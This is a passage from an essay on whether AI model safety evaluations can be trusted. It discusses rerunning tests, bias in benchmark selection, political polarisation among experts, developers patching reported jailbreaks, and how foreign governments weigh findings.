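| Foreign governments | Open-weight models, if they have testers, and closed models if they can get access | Secret intelligence, and models that another government keeps from them |

In the invented example used earlier, a reader with a 30% suspicion that someone had fixed the verdict could raise her estimate of danger from 20% to only 39% after a flag. An engineer with the same suspicion can download the model and rerun the test. If she gets the same flag, she can raise her estimate to 69%, the same as if she had never doubted the verdict, because the officials' motives no longer matter. If she instead runs a different test, whose errors are independent of the first one's, and it also flags the model, she can raise her estimate to 85%.

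Rerunning a test can show that a score was false, but not whether the choice of tests was biased. If someone picked nine benchmarks to embarrass a foreign model, an engineer who repeats them will get the same poor results. She can still see which benchmarks were used and add others.

The chance to check a finding protects technical people from politics more than expertise does. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, found that political ideology predicted what American critical care doctors believed about Covid treatments, as it did for laypeople. The doctors knew medicine, but none of them could run a clinical trial at a patient's bedside. Their polarisation came partly from differences in the information they saw and partly from differences in how they read the same information. It was associated with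 a preference for partisan cable news, not with exposure to research. An engineer reading a summary of a classified test is in much the same position, unable to check the result.

Developers can often check a fault faster than anyone. If a tester sends a company a jailbreak, its staff can try it that afternoon, and whatever they think of the government, they have good reason to fix it before an attacker finds it. They usually dispute how serious the fault is. Anthropic, for example, trained a filter to block the technique Amazon had found in Fable 5 while insisting that the technique was minor. Voters should give weight to a developer's admission that its own model has a fault, which it would rather not make, and much less weight to its assurance that the fault is harmless.

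Engineers' confidence in a test result persuades the public only if the public trusts the engineers. Voters who don't understand the benchmark can still understand that a laboratory with no stake in the result has repeated the test. But Fauci's experience suggests that this will help only as long as people don't see the laboratory's scientists as aligned with a party.

Foreign governments consider the tester's interests as well as its methods. China's state security minister took American claims about Mythos seriously, perhaps because Americans were reporting a danger in an American product. A Chinese official has more reason to doubt an American finding that DeepSeek is insecure, but Chinese laboratories can rerun the published parts of the test. Most governments have no such laboratories, so they have to judge the report by the reputation of the country that issued it, as Pew's respondents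 seem to have done.
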